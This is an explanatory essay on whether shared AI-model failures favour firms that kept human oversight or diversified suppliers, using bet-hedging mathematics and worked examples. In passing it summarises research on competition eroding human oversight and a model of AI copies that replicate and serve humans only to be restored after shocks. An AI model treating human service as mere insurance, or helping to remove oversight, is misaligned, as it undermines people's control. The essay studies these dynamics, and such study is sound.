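# Shared failures and selection for caution: when correlated shocks reward firms that kept human oversight or different suppliers

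## What is the dispute about failures that strike many firms at once?

A common-mode failure occurs when one fault or event makes many systems or firms fail together because they share a component, supplier or method. Firms that hand their work to artificial intelligence (AI) run this risk when they rely on the same few models, since a fault in one model can stop work at every firm that uses it at once. The dispute is about whether firms that kept people in charge of the work, or bought their AI from a different supplier, end up with more of the market after such a failure.

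Nobody has argued this out in one place. The pieces come from AI-safety research, the economics of competition, a newsletter about cloud computing and evolutionary biology. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. Competition favours firms that remove human oversight. Checking by people costs wages and time, so a firm that drops it can charge less and deliver sooner than a firm that keeps it.
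2. Automation sometimes fails, and the failures cost most to the firms that delegated most. If the losses are large enough, caution pays after all.
3. The objection: competitors that share models and suppliers fail together. When all of them lose at once, none has gained on any other, so the failure cannot select for caution.
4. The reply: in evolutionary biology, shocks shared across a population select for hedged types more strongly than independent shocks do. On this view the sharing makes the case for caution stronger.

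### Firms, risks and two kinds of caution

Selection among firms is a change in the market shares of different types of firm because the types grow or survive at different rates. Suppose two types start with half the market each, and one grows by 10% a year while the other, which pays for human checking, grows by 7%. After ten years the faster-growing type holds about 57% of the market, even though every firm has grown. If a failure then destroys 40% of every firm's business, the split is still 57 to 43.

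An exposed firm has delegated work to automation that the shared failure can disable. A cautious firm pays for human oversight, a different supplier or some other fallback, which in the example reduces its growth by three points a year. Both labels are relative to a particular failure. For example, a firm that buys from an unusual AI supplier is cautious with respect to a fault in the popular model but exposed to a power cut that stops both suppliers.

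Some risks average out across firms and others don't. A warehouse fire is an idiosyncratic risk, meaning that whether one firm has a fire is independent of whether the others do. If a thousand firms each have a 1% chance of a fire in a given year, about ten warehouses burn every year, and the group's losses stay close to 1%. Drought is an aggregate risk, with the same outcome for everyone exposed to it. A thousand farms in one region might each face the same 1% yearly chance of drought, but they would all lose the crop in the same year, typically once a century, and have good harvests in the other ninety-nine years.

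*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) likewise divides the errors of AI systems into an idiosyncratic part and a common part that comes from shared training data, design and blind spots. A common-mode failure in a popular model therefore hits all the firms that use it at once, like a drought. Whether it affects the whole market this way depends on how many firms use the model and whether the others can keep working while those firms are down.

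Caution takes two forms that are easily confused. A freight broker might keep dispatchers who can still book loads by telephone, or it might automate booking completely but use a model from a company that its rivals do not use. The dispatchers protect against almost any failure of the automation, provided they can do the job, and staying able to do it takes regular practice. In Bauer's model, a provider's staff rescue a failed job with a probability that rises with their skill, and that skill decays unless they handle a share of ordinary jobs. Having someone sign off on the output is not enough. Using a different supplier requires no dispatchers, but it helps only as far as its model's faults differ from those of the popular model.

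Researchers disagree somewhat about how much variety people bring. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, describes humans as more varied than shared models and therefore more stabilising. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people make correlated errors too. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Both views can be right, because people who share a bias may still keep working on a day when a shared model stops working.

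### The pressure to drop oversight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. They attribute much of this loss to competition. A company that insists on strict human oversight is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not, and those who go along with the trend replace those who resist it. This can happen even if nobody wants less human control, as long as oversight costs more than it visibly returns in an ordinary year.

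*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, asks for a concrete comparison between the pressure of ruthless competition and people's self-interested reasons not to lose control completely. It mainly argues that it is hard to believe even the heads of leading states and AI companies would lose power if the AI is well aligned (that is, if it does what the people in charge intend). On oversight inside a business, it concedes that a person could compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible with no oversight. But it also objects that handing decisions to a competent and aligned system may be an improvement. In that case, a firm that keeps people in the loop pays for oversight without benefiting from it, since caution gives a firm an advantage only if failures happen.

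The formal models of competitive pressure mostly concern companies that develop AI, and they apply only by analogy to firms that use it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies may each prefer a slower and safer race, but none can easily slow down alone. If one company can credibly commit to moving cautiously, the model predicts that its competitors should slow down too.

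*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers who each decide whether to release a product now or test it first, where an early release wins a larger share of the market. In the model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the safety of the two products becomes more closely correlated. This is because a head start is valuable when both products turn out safe and the firms go on competing, and correlation makes that outcome more probable. The effect operates before anything has failed, so similarity between competitors could push firms towards haste even if shared failures later reward caution.

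### Failures as a counterweight

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains the clearest statement of the opposing force. They expect firms to be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, and the resulting safety risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control." They predict that market forces will provide most of this check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation will support it.

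Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture and deployed its cars conservatively, came out ahead. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. They think the link between safety and success in these cases is causal.

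The examples cover a handful of companies, and the market did not act alone, since regulators took away Cruise's licence. More important for this dispute, each failure hit a single company. Waymo kept its licence when Cruise lost its own, so customers had an alternative. The essay also says that the check works only if people can trace the harm to the product. They usually can after a car crash but mostly cannot with social media, where, the essay argues, market forces did too little to make companies careful.

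### The objection: nobody loses ground when everybody fails

The objection starts from the observation that AI users resemble one another more than self-driving car companies do. Danielsson notes that only a handful of vendors operate at the frontier and expects most public and private institutions to end up running the same few models. This is usually called monoculture, a market in which most firms rely on the same or very similar systems. Choi and colleagues write that in sectors such as finance and health care, a bug in one widely used system could disrupt many organisations at once.

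Firms can end up in a monoculture even when each one chooses rationally. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared hiring algorithm is slightly more accurate than any firm's private method. Each firm therefore adopts the shared algorithm, but in some cases the firms together make worse hires than if they had all kept their own methods.

*When everybody's down, nobody is*, a Good Tech Things newsletter piece about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), states the objection most plainly. It observes that developers were mostly not angry with the tools that had stopped working, and that no company's brand was damaged, not even AWS's. It argues that customers do not leave over an outage of this kind because they have nowhere to go. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about tracing harm helps to explain why. Customers could trace this failure, but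 only to a supplier that everybody used, so they learned nothing from it about which firm to prefer.

The piece separately claims that a company that avoids AWS goes down anyway, because its vendors, their vendors and many of its customers depend on AWS. Its example is a data service hosted in Stockholm and used by a German engineer's team. The service had trouble during the outage because one of its components relied on Docker Hub, a site that distributes software packages. If the claim is generally true, precautions are a waste of money even in the year of the disaster. If it is only partly true, some firms stay up, and it matters whether stranded customers can reach them.

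This evidence is thin. It is one writer's reading of the mood online after one outage, with no figures on sales or market share. The writer also estimates that such outages come every 12 to 18 months, so customers have learned to wait them out. One reader answered that people might feel differently if their ambulance failed to arrive. Still, the logic carries over easily to AI. If every insurer in a market assesses claims with the same model and the model breaks, no insurer looks worse than its competitors. The newsletter does not discuss AI, though, so applying its argument to firms that have cut human oversight is an inference.

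### The reply: shared shocks favour those who hedge

In biology, bet-hedging means accepting a lower average result in return for less variation over time. The standard example is a desert annual that keeps some of its seeds dormant in the soil. It leaves fewer descendants in wet years than a plant whose seeds all sprout at once, but it still has seeds after a drought that kills every seedling and leaves the other plant with no descendants.

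Dormancy helps a plant because drought kills its seedlings together. If each seedling's risk of dying were independent, some would survive every year, and the plant with the higher average number of surviving offspring would win in the long run. A loss that strikes a whole type at once reduces the base for all of that type's later growth, whereas scattered losses average out within the year. Shared shocks are therefore the reason hedging evolves in biology, whereas according to the objection they cancel selection.

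Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an example using copies of an AI agent. In 80% of generations the environment rewards copies that complete a task, and in the other 20% it rewards copies that follow a rule of conduct. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But a lineage made up only of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage with the fastest long-run growth splits its copies 80 to 20, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change if copies that choose wrongly still leave some successors.

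The closest published model to the reply is in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two of the same researchers. The paper starts from the fact that copies of one AI model share weights (the numbers that training produces) and infrastructure, so one failure can strike all of them. It calls this systematic risk, another name for aggregate risk. Some copies spend a fraction *c* of their resources on serving humans, and the rest spend everything on replicating. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability *p* of a shock, after which copies need restoring, and people prefer to restore the ones that have served them.

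In the simplest version, people identify the helpful copies perfectly and offer no other reward, and the copies cannot restore themselves. Selection then favours lineages in which a share *p*/*c* of the copies serve humans, up to all of them, where *p* is the chance of a shock in each cycle and *c* is the fraction by which serving humans reduces a copy's growth in a normal cycle. If shocks occur in 5% of cycles and the reduction is 20%, the favoured share is a quarter of the copies. Serving humans slows the lineage's growth in every normal cycle, but it persists because it insures the lineage against the shared failure.

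The same model also covers the objection. If people restore helpful and unhelpful copies alike, the share that selection favours falls to zero, however often shocks occur. A shared shock helps the hedged type only if that type gets through it better than the others.

No published model appears to apply bet-hedging to companies deciding how much human oversight to keep. In Lo and Zhao's model, the competitors are lineages of AI systems that hedge by keeping the goodwill of the humans who repair them, whereas a cautious firm relies on its own staff or its other supplier. Bauer models human fallback skill but not selection among firms. Choi and colleagues model correlation between competitors, but they study when products come out, not which firms outgrow the others after a crash. The claim that shared AI failures would favour firms with human oversight is therefore an inference that needs testing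 against how firms actually grow, fail and recover. Hedden and Raghavan give a reason to be careful with biological analogies. They examine the familiar comparison between algorithmic monoculture and a field planted with a single crop and, after working through the objections, judge monoculture less harmful than its critics had supposed. The comparison between firms and desert plants is weak in at least one respect, because a firm, unlike a seed, can copy its rival's backup plan the week after an outage.

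## Why does selection punish shared shocks more than independent ones?

The answer depends on how growth compounds. A firm's size after many periods is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor for each period, where a factor of 1.10 means 10% growth. Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.05 in every period. Exposed firms grow by a factor of 1.10 in a normal period and shrink to 0.30 of their size in a failure. Cautious firms grow by a factor of 1.05 in every period, assuming the failure leaves them untouched.

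An exposed firm has a 5% chance of failing in the next period whether shocks are shared or independent. Its average growth factor is 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.06 either way, which is higher than 1.05, so a manager who compares these averages will delegate in both cases. But the exposed firms as a group do much worse if they all fail in the same period.

### Adding up and multiplying

When failures are independent, about 500 of 10,000 exposed firms of similar size fail in any given period, and the other 9,500 or so grow. Their combined size grows by a factor very close to 1.06 each period, so after *t* periods it is about 1.06^*t* times its starting size. The growth rate is the log of that multiple divided by *t*, which is the log of the mean growth factor, ln 1.06, or about 0.058.

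When one draw decides the outcome for all exposed firms, the whole type grows or shrinks together. In a run of 100 periods with the expected five failures, its size is multiplied by 1.10 ninety-five times and by 0.30 five times. Over time the share of failure periods settles at 5%, so the growth rate settles at the mean of the log growth factor, 0.95 × ln 1.10 + 0.05 × ln 0.30, or about 0.030. This corresponds to a constant growth factor of about 1.031, the geometric mean, which is lower than the cautious firms' 1.05.

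| Type of firm | Growth factor per period | Size after 100 periods, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, independent failures | 1.06 | 339 |
| Cautious | 1.05 | 132 |
| Exposed, shared failures (five in 100 periods) | 1.031 | 21 |

The same derivation works for any numbers. If the growth factor is *a* in a normal period and *b* in a failure, and a failure has probability *p*, the two growth rates are:

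- independent failures: ln[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*]
- shared failures: (1 − *p*) ln *a* + *p* ln *b*

The shared rate is lower whenever *a* and *b* differ, by Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the average of the logs of two different numbers is below the log of their average. Independent outcomes add up within a period, whereas shared ones multiply across periods. A type that has lost 70% of its business needs about 13 normal periods to recover.

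The geometric mean is approximately the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. In the example the variance is 0.0304, so the approximation gives 1.06 − 0.0304/2.12, or about 1.046, while the exact figure is 1.031. The approximation works well when growth fluctuates mildly, but here it captures only about half of the gap between the two means because the loss is rare and very large.

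If each type of firm starts with half the market, a normal period reduces the cautious firms' share to 48.8%, while a shared failure raises it to 77.8%. One shared failure makes up for about 27 normal periods, and shared failures happen about once in 20 periods. With independent failures, the cautious firms lose a little market share every period and never win it back.

Even when failures are shared, cautious firms win only if caution doesn't reduce their growth too much. When failures are independent, they win only if they give up less than 4 points of growth in a normal period (the difference between 1.10 and 1.06). When failures are shared, they can give up almost 7 points and still win. The cautious firms in the example give up 5, so the outcome depends on whether failures are shared. If they still give up 5 points but the probability of failure changes, the exposed firms win whether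 or not failures are shared when that probability is below about 3.6%, and the cautious firms win in both cases when it is above 6.25%.

The figure of 1.06 also requires the exposed firms' business to stay spread over many firms. Each firm compounds its own good and bad periods, so the typical exposed firm grows by a factor of only about 1.031 a period even when failures are independent. The total grows faster because a lucky minority of firms has few failures. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) gives an extreme case, in which every family in a population either quadruples or dies out each period with equal probability. With an unlimited number of families, the population doubles every period even though nearly every family eventually dies out. If the number is limited, the whole population eventually dies out too. Similarly, if a few lucky firms come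 to hold most of the exposed type's business, a failure at one of them is nearly a failure of the whole type, so the risk becomes aggregate even without a shared supplier.

### From population growth to attitudes to risk

Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* that, because the two means differ, a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches 1. For example, if a population is multiplied by either 1.6 or 0.5 each generation, with equal probability, its expected size rises by 5% a generation, since the two factors average 1.05. But one good and one bad generation together multiply it by 0.8, so over many generations it almost always shrinks toward zero.

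The expected size is high only because a few very lucky histories produce enormous populations. In the firm example, too, the exposed type still averages 339 times its starting size across all possible histories after 100 periods of shared risk. Almost a quarter of that average comes from histories with no failures, which have a probability of about 0.6%.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asked what attitude to risk natural selection would produce. In a fixed environment, selection favours the type that maximises its expected number of offspring. In a random environment, it favours a type that is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to risk correlated across all individuals. With the firms' numbers, such a type would choose the exposed firms' gamble over a guaranteed growth factor of 1.05 if failures were independent, but would choose the guaranteed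 growth if they were shared.

That is odd by the standards of expected utility theory, the usual economic account of rational choice, in which only an individual's own outcomes and their probabilities matter. Robson found that the favoured type may even choose a gamble that is "first-order stochastically dominated", meaning that another gamble offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. If the good outcome of the independent gamble in the example falls from 1.10 to 1.095 and the shared gamble stays the same, any individual has worse prospects with the independent gamble. Yet a large type that takes it grows by a factor of about 1.055 a period, against 1.031 for a type that takes the shared one.

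There is some evidence that people treat shared risks differently from independent ones. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a short mailing-list post, conjectures that Robson's result may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse, though there are other possible explanations. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report firmer evidence from laboratory experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino, which found a significant difference even when only the subjects in the room shared the outcome.

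Selection among firms would work without any of this psychology, as long as firms of one type keep their policy long enough and their growth compounds.

### Rates and factors

The models so far divide time into generations or periods. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) let births and deaths happen continuously. They found that for a large class of shocks, those that change birth and death rates, selection produces the same attitude to shared risk as to independent risk.

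Continuously compounded growth rates add over time, whereas growth factors multiply. A population that grows at continuously compounded rates of 2% a year for half the time and 8% for the other half ends up the same size as one that grows at a steady 5%. The swings don't reduce its final size, even though they affect every member at once. If this held for firms, the reply would seem to have no basis.

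Robson and Samuelson (2019) argue in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that the two results do not conflict. The results differ because each model suggests comparing shared risk with a different riskless alternative, not because one model uses continuous time and the other discrete time. A growth rate *r* that lasts for one period is the same as a growth factor of *e*^*r*, so both models can describe the same gamble. Shared risk is exactly as good as steady growth at the mean rate, but worse than steady growth at the mean factor.

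As a continuous rate per period, a growth factor of 1.10 is about 9.5%, 0.30 is about −120%, and 1.05 is about 4.9%. With shared failures, the exposed firms' mean rate is 3.0%. Under neutrality, they do as well as firms growing at a steady 3.0%, so they still lose to the cautious firms, which grow at about 4.9%.

But the reply also includes the claim that the exposed firms would have won if their failures had been independent, and neutrality could undermine that claim. In Robatto and Szentes's setting, independent risk to rates yields only the mean rate, the same as shared risk. Heller and Robson show that this equality holds if an individual's luck has no bearing on its offspring's luck. If offspring instead keep their parent's birth rate until the next draw, the growth of lucky families compounds, and independent risk yields more than the mean rate. In a simplified version where everyone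 draws afresh at fixed intervals, the population grows at the log of the mean growth factor, as in the discrete model.

Heller and Robson say that correlation between parents and offspring speeds up growth, while correlation across a generation slows it down. Firms seem closer to the parent-offspring case, because the business a firm adds in a good month stays with that firm and keeps growing with it. This comparison is an inference from their model, which is about birth rates.

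Neutrality also requires that birth and death rates do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson consider a population in which nobody reproduces before a certain age and everyone reproduces at a constant rate afterwards. In this population, shared variation in fertility slows growth, because the wait before reproduction acts like the gap between generations in a discrete model. They measure aversion to shared risk on a scale where 0 is neutrality and 1 is the logarithmic rule of Robson's 1996 paper. If reproduction starts at 15 and continues at 0.1 births a year, the aversion is 0.66.

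However, age structure doesn't always make shared shocks worse than independent ones. Robson and Samuelson look at small, rare shocks that hit only one age group. They find that shared shocks to fertility slow growth if they hit older ages but speed it up if they hit young ones, while shared shocks to the mortality rate speed it up at any age. The effect also depends on which quantity varies. In an example with two ages, shared variation in the probability of surviving is harmful, but shared variation in the mortality rate, which determines that probability, is beneficial. So shared and independent risks are equal only in a special case, but shared risk isn't always worse.

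### Which description fits a sudden failure

Robatto and Szentes provide most of the answer by distinguishing two kinds of shared risk. Environmental variations change birth and death rates, and the neutral result applies to them. Natural disasters cause an instantaneous drop in population, and for these, selection still produces less tolerance of shared risk than of independent risk. In an interview (Becker 2017, *How We Face Risk*), Robatto gives earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters, and changes in the supply of food and water as examples of environmental variations.

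A simple calculation shows why sudden drops are different. Suppose disasters strike at an average rate of 0.05 a year and each destroys 70% of whatever it hits. If they strike firms independently, a small fraction of firms lose 70% in any short stretch of time, which reduces the type's growth by 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 percentage points a year. If they strike all the firms together, the reduction is 0.05 × ln(1/0.30), or about 6.0 points. The calculation is in continuous time, so the gap isn't an artefact of dividing time into periods.

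The difference between shared and independent shocks depends heavily on how much each disaster destroys. If each destroyed only 10%, independent strikes would lower growth by 0.50 points a year and shared ones by 0.53, a difference almost too small to notice. If each destroyed everything, independent strikes would lower growth by 5 points a year, while the first shared strike would wipe out the type. The argument that shared failures favour caution therefore applies mainly to severe failures.

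A common-mode failure in AI counts as a disaster when exposed firms lose a large part of their customers, capital or contracts within days. A shared model whose advice gets slightly worse over several years is closer to an environmental variation. An outage that lasts an afternoon may be neither, however many firms it stops, because the factor of 0.30 represents business that the firm has lost and must rebuild. If all the customers return the next morning, the factor for that period is close to 1.10 and selection has almost nothing to act on.

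### Why the best population mixes degrees of caution

So far every member of a type has made the same choice. Heller and Nehama (2023) show in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that a population facing shared risk can usually do better if its members differ. In their example, a safe option gives each individual one offspring, while a risky option gives everyone who takes it either 4 offspring or 0.25, with equal probability. If everyone chooses the same option, the population doesn't grow in the long run, even when that option is the risky one, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. But if half choose each, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in a good generation and 0.625 in a bad one. The geometric mean of those two is 1.25, so the population grows by 25% a generation in the long run.

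An even split works because the safe half limits the damage in bad generations. The population then splits evenly again, which moves part of what the safe half preserved back into the risky option before the next good generation. The same logic applies to the lineage of AI agents that Brennan and colleagues split 80 to 20.

Heller and Nehama prove that it is best for some individuals to play safe and others to take the risk when the safe option's value lies between the risky option's harmonic and arithmetic means. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, and it weights bad outcomes even more heavily than the geometric mean does. Everyone should play safe if the safe option is worth at least the arithmetic mean, and everyone should take the risk if it is worth no more than the harmonic mean. The mixture could evolve through differences in risk aversion, ranging from people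 who value a gamble at its arithmetic mean to people who value it at its harmonic mean.

A rough version of this spread yields nearly as much growth as the exact one. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million generations, each with a randomly drawn safe and risky option. The best population of identical individuals, who all valued gambles at their geometric mean, fell 2.1% short of the best possible growth factor. A population with degrees of risk aversion spread evenly between the two extremes fell only 0.14% short.

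In the firm example, the exposed gamble has an arithmetic mean of 1.06 and a harmonic mean of about 0.97. The cautious firms' 1.05 lies between the two, so a mixture is best, with an exposed share of 28% by the theorem. The mixture is multiplied by 1.064 in a normal period and by 0.84 in a failure. Its geometric mean is about 1.0515, slightly more than the 1.05 of pure caution.

Heller and Nehama assume a single genotype whose members develop different attitudes, so the population returns to the same proportions in every generation. Rival firms have no such mechanism. When a shared failure shrinks the exposed firms, the cautious ones have no reason to hand business back to them, and with these numbers the exposed share drifts towards zero in the long run. The model therefore does not forecast that 28% of firms in a market will be exposed.

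The result applies better to a single company. A chain that ran 28% of its branches without human oversight and kept people in charge of the rest would, in the long run, slightly outgrow both a fully automated rival and a fully cautious one. For this to work, it would have to move money and staff back into the automated branches after every failure and make sure those branches could fail without stopping the others.

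## Does it matter whether cautious firms are hit as well?

The calculations so far assumed that a shared failure leaves cautious firms untouched, whereas the objection assumes that it hits every firm. The reply is about exposed firms failing together, and the objection is about cautious firms failing alongside them. An equation from evolutionary biology has a separate term for each of these two cases.

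### An equation for the change in market share

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, review how a type's share of a population should change from one generation to the next when success fluctuates. They use a method from Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, who split the variability of a whole type into the variability of its members and the correlations among them. With cautious firms as type 1 and exposed firms as type 2, the expected change in the cautious firms' share is approximately

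E[Δ*q*₁] ≈ *q*₁*q*₂ × { (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) + *q*₂*ρ*₂*σ*₂² − *q*₁*ρ*₁*σ*₁² + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*ρ*₁₂*σ*₁*σ*₂ }

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two market shares, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the arithmetic means of the growth factors, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of a single firm's growth factor over time. The within-type correlations *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure how strongly two randomly chosen firms of the same type tend to do well or badly in the same periods. The between-type correlation *ρ*₁₂ measures this for one cautious firm and one exposed firm.

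The difference in means favours whichever type does better on average. In the running example, exposed firms get 1.10 with probability 0.95 and 0.30 with probability 0.05, while cautious firms always get 1.05. The means are 1.06 for exposed firms and 1.05 for cautious ones, so this term is −0.01 and counts against caution.

The next two terms are about variability. A firm's variance matters only in proportion to the correlation between firms of its type, because independent gains and losses average out over many firms. An exposed firm's variance is 0.0304. If thousands of exposed firms fail independently, their correlation *ρ*₂ is close to 0 and the variance hardly counts, but if they all fail together, *ρ*₂ is 1 and it counts in full.

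When a type's returns vary, its expected share falls and its rival's rises, and the effect is stronger when the type is common. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, traces this to share being a ratio. A type that has most of the market can't gain much share in a good period but can lose a lot in a bad one. For example, a shared failure that lifts cautious firms from 10% of the market to 28% when exposed firms are common would lift them only from 90% to 97% when exposed firms are rare.

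The last term contains the correlation between the two types. When that correlation is positive, the term disadvantages the rarer type. The term is zero when the two types have equal shares.

Like the approximation for the geometric mean, the equation assumes small fluctuations, so it shows which quantities matter, but the numbers have to come from the exact growth factors.

### When the failure spares the cautious

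If cautious firms are never hit, their variance is zero and so is the last term, which leaves −0.01 + *q*₂*ρ*₂ × 0.0304 inside the braces. When each type holds half the market and failures are independent, cautious firms lose on average about a quarter of a percentage point of market share per period. When failures are fully shared, the equation gives them an average gain of 0.13 points. The exact gain is 0.28 points, because the approximation understates the effect of a large loss. A higher within-type correlation among exposed firms therefore strengthens selection for caution, as claimed in the reply.

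Cautious firms can outgrow exposed ones in the long run even if the correlation isn't perfect. Suppose that in each period a random fraction of the exposed firms depend on the shared model, while the others face the same 5% risk independently. With the example's growth factors, cautious firms come out ahead once that fraction passes about 68%, at which point a shared failure hits about seven in ten exposed firms. This threshold assumes that the firms depending on the model are redrawn each period. If the same firms were independent of it every time, they would form a third type, whose total business would grow by a factor of 1.06 a period and outgrow the cautious firms as well.

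In *Shared environmental risk selects asymmetric inheritance of a protective reserve*, Thommen (2026) found a threshold of the same kind in a model of dividing cells. Each cell divides a reserve between two daughters, and the reserve is a disadvantage in good conditions but protective in bad ones. Thommen varied only the fraction of environmental change that all lineages share, keeping each lineage's own odds the same. Equal division gave the fastest growth when that fraction was low. Above about 0.52, lineages grew faster if one daughter received roughly four-fifths of the reserve. This threshold depends heavily on the model, though. When protection rose in proportion to the reserve up to a ceiling, unequal division was better only if nearly all the risk was shared.

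Firms can rise and fall together in this way without coordinating or even knowing of each other. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) illustrates this with a population whose members never interact. Sunshine rewards one action in 80% of generations and rain rewards the other in the rest, the same odds as in Brennan and colleagues' example of AI agents. Here too, the type that splits its bets 80 to 20 grows fastest, although its members do worse on average than those that always bet on sunshine.

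Zhang and colleagues argue that individuals exposed to the same risks prosper and suffer at the same times. This makes selection seem to act on groups, some of which sacrifice individual success for the common good, though no such sacrifice is needed. An insurer and a freight broker that have never dealt with each other belong to one group in this sense if the same model runs their operations.

Members of a group can also behave differently and still have the same exposure. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, islanders live by farming or mining, and both depend on the weather and the terrain. Some types achieve the best balance between the two risks by only farming, some by only mining and some by doing both, and all of these types grow equally fast. This suggests grouping firms by how much business they would lose in a given failure, whether they limit the loss with trained staff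 or with a second supplier.

### When it hits everyone

Now suppose the failure hits both types equally hard and at the same time. Both types then have the same variance *σ*² and all three correlations are 1, so the last three terms add up to *σ*² × (*q*₂ − *q*₁ + *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is zero. Only the difference in means is left, which is now just the running cost of caution.

If a failure cuts exposed firms' growth factor from 1.10 to 0.30, the same proportional loss cuts cautious firms' growth factor from 1.05 to about 0.29. Cautious firms that start with half the market then have 48.8% after the failure, the same share as after a normal period. The objection therefore holds in this case. The correlation among exposed firms' losses makes no difference, because the cautious firms' losses match them.

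Most real precautions would give only partial protection. The table shows what happens if exposed firms still shrink to 0.30 while cautious firms do better or worse. The exposed firms' long-run growth factor is 1.031 throughout.

| Cautious firms' growth factor in a failure | Their market share after one failure, starting from 50% | Their long-run growth factor | Type that wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
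| 1.05 (untouched) | 77.8% | 1.050 | Cautious |
| 0.80 | 72.7% | 1.036 | Cautious |
| 0.60 | 66.7% | 1.021 | Exposed |
| 0.29 (hit equally hard) | 48.8% | 0.984 | Exposed |

Cautious firms that shrink to 0.60 of their size in a shared failure come out of it with two-thirds of the market, but they still lose in the long run. On average there are 19 normal periods for every failure, and in each one exposed firms outgrow cautious firms by a factor of 1.10/1.05, which compounds to 2.42 over the 19 periods. Exposed firms keep 0.30 of their business in a failure, so cautious firms must keep at least 2.42 × 0.30, or about 0.73, of theirs to make up for their slower growth.

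In general, if exposed firms have growth factors *a* in a normal period and *b* in a failure, and cautious firms have *c* and *d*, cautious firms win when

*d*/*b* > (*a*/*c*)^((1 − *p*)/*p*)

The threshold depends heavily on how often failures occur. If *p* is 10%, cautious firms can shrink to 0.46 of their size and still win, but if it is 4%, they have to keep 0.92. The threshold also falls when caution reduces normal growth less. With failures at 5%, it drops to about 0.43 if cautious firms' normal growth factor is 1.08 instead of 1.05.

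The condition also implies that cautious firms can lose even if they escape the shared failure completely. With the original numbers, they lose unless the failure shrinks exposed firms to below about 43% of their size. Shrinking them by 40% would not be enough.

### Why failing at different times is not enough

Cautious firms can win even with a high between-type correlation, because correlation measures only the timing of losses, not their size. Cautious firms that shrink to 0.80 in every shared failure have a between-type correlation of 1 with exposed firms, but they still win because their losses are smaller.

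Conversely, cautious firms can pay for a different supplier and, as a type, gain nothing in the long run. Suppose they all use one unpopular model that fails as often as the popular one and does as much damage. The two models fail independently, so the cautious firms gain market share when the popular model fails and lose it when their own does. Their long-run growth factor is 0.984, the same as if the two models always failed together, because a type's geometric mean depends only on its own record.

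Cautious firms have a temporary advantage while they are rare if their failures are independent of other firms' failures. When the variances are equal and all firms of a type fail together, the last three terms of the equation simplify to (*q*₂ − *q*₁)(1 − *ρ*₁₂)*σ*². This is positive when cautious firms have the smaller share and *ρ*₁₂ is below 1. If they start with 10% of the market in the example, their expected share after one period is 10.1%, compared with 9.6% if the two models fail together. The increase comes from the few cases in which only the popular model fails and their share jumps to 28%. In most histories, their share drifts down.

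Frank points out that this advantage of rarity does not preserve both types in a single large market, where chance swings eventually let one take over. It can preserve both if competition happens separately in many places whose fluctuations are independent. For firms, these places would be local markets with a fixed amount of business in each, but a failure at a worldwide AI supplier would hit them all at once.

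The objection and the reply are therefore compatible. Which one applies to a particular failure depends on how much business cautious firms keep while exposed firms lose theirs.

### Wet years and dry years

A type can reduce its losses from shared shocks in two ways, which Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate with an example that Seger and Brockmann published in 1987. An annual plant lives where each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and every plant has the same weather. One type does best in dry years and another in wet years. A third is a generalist that does moderately well in both. The fourth is a diversifier, and each of its seeds has a 44% chance of growing into a dry-year specialist and otherwise becomes a wet-year specialist. The table gives each type's relative reproductive success, where 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

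| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversifier | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

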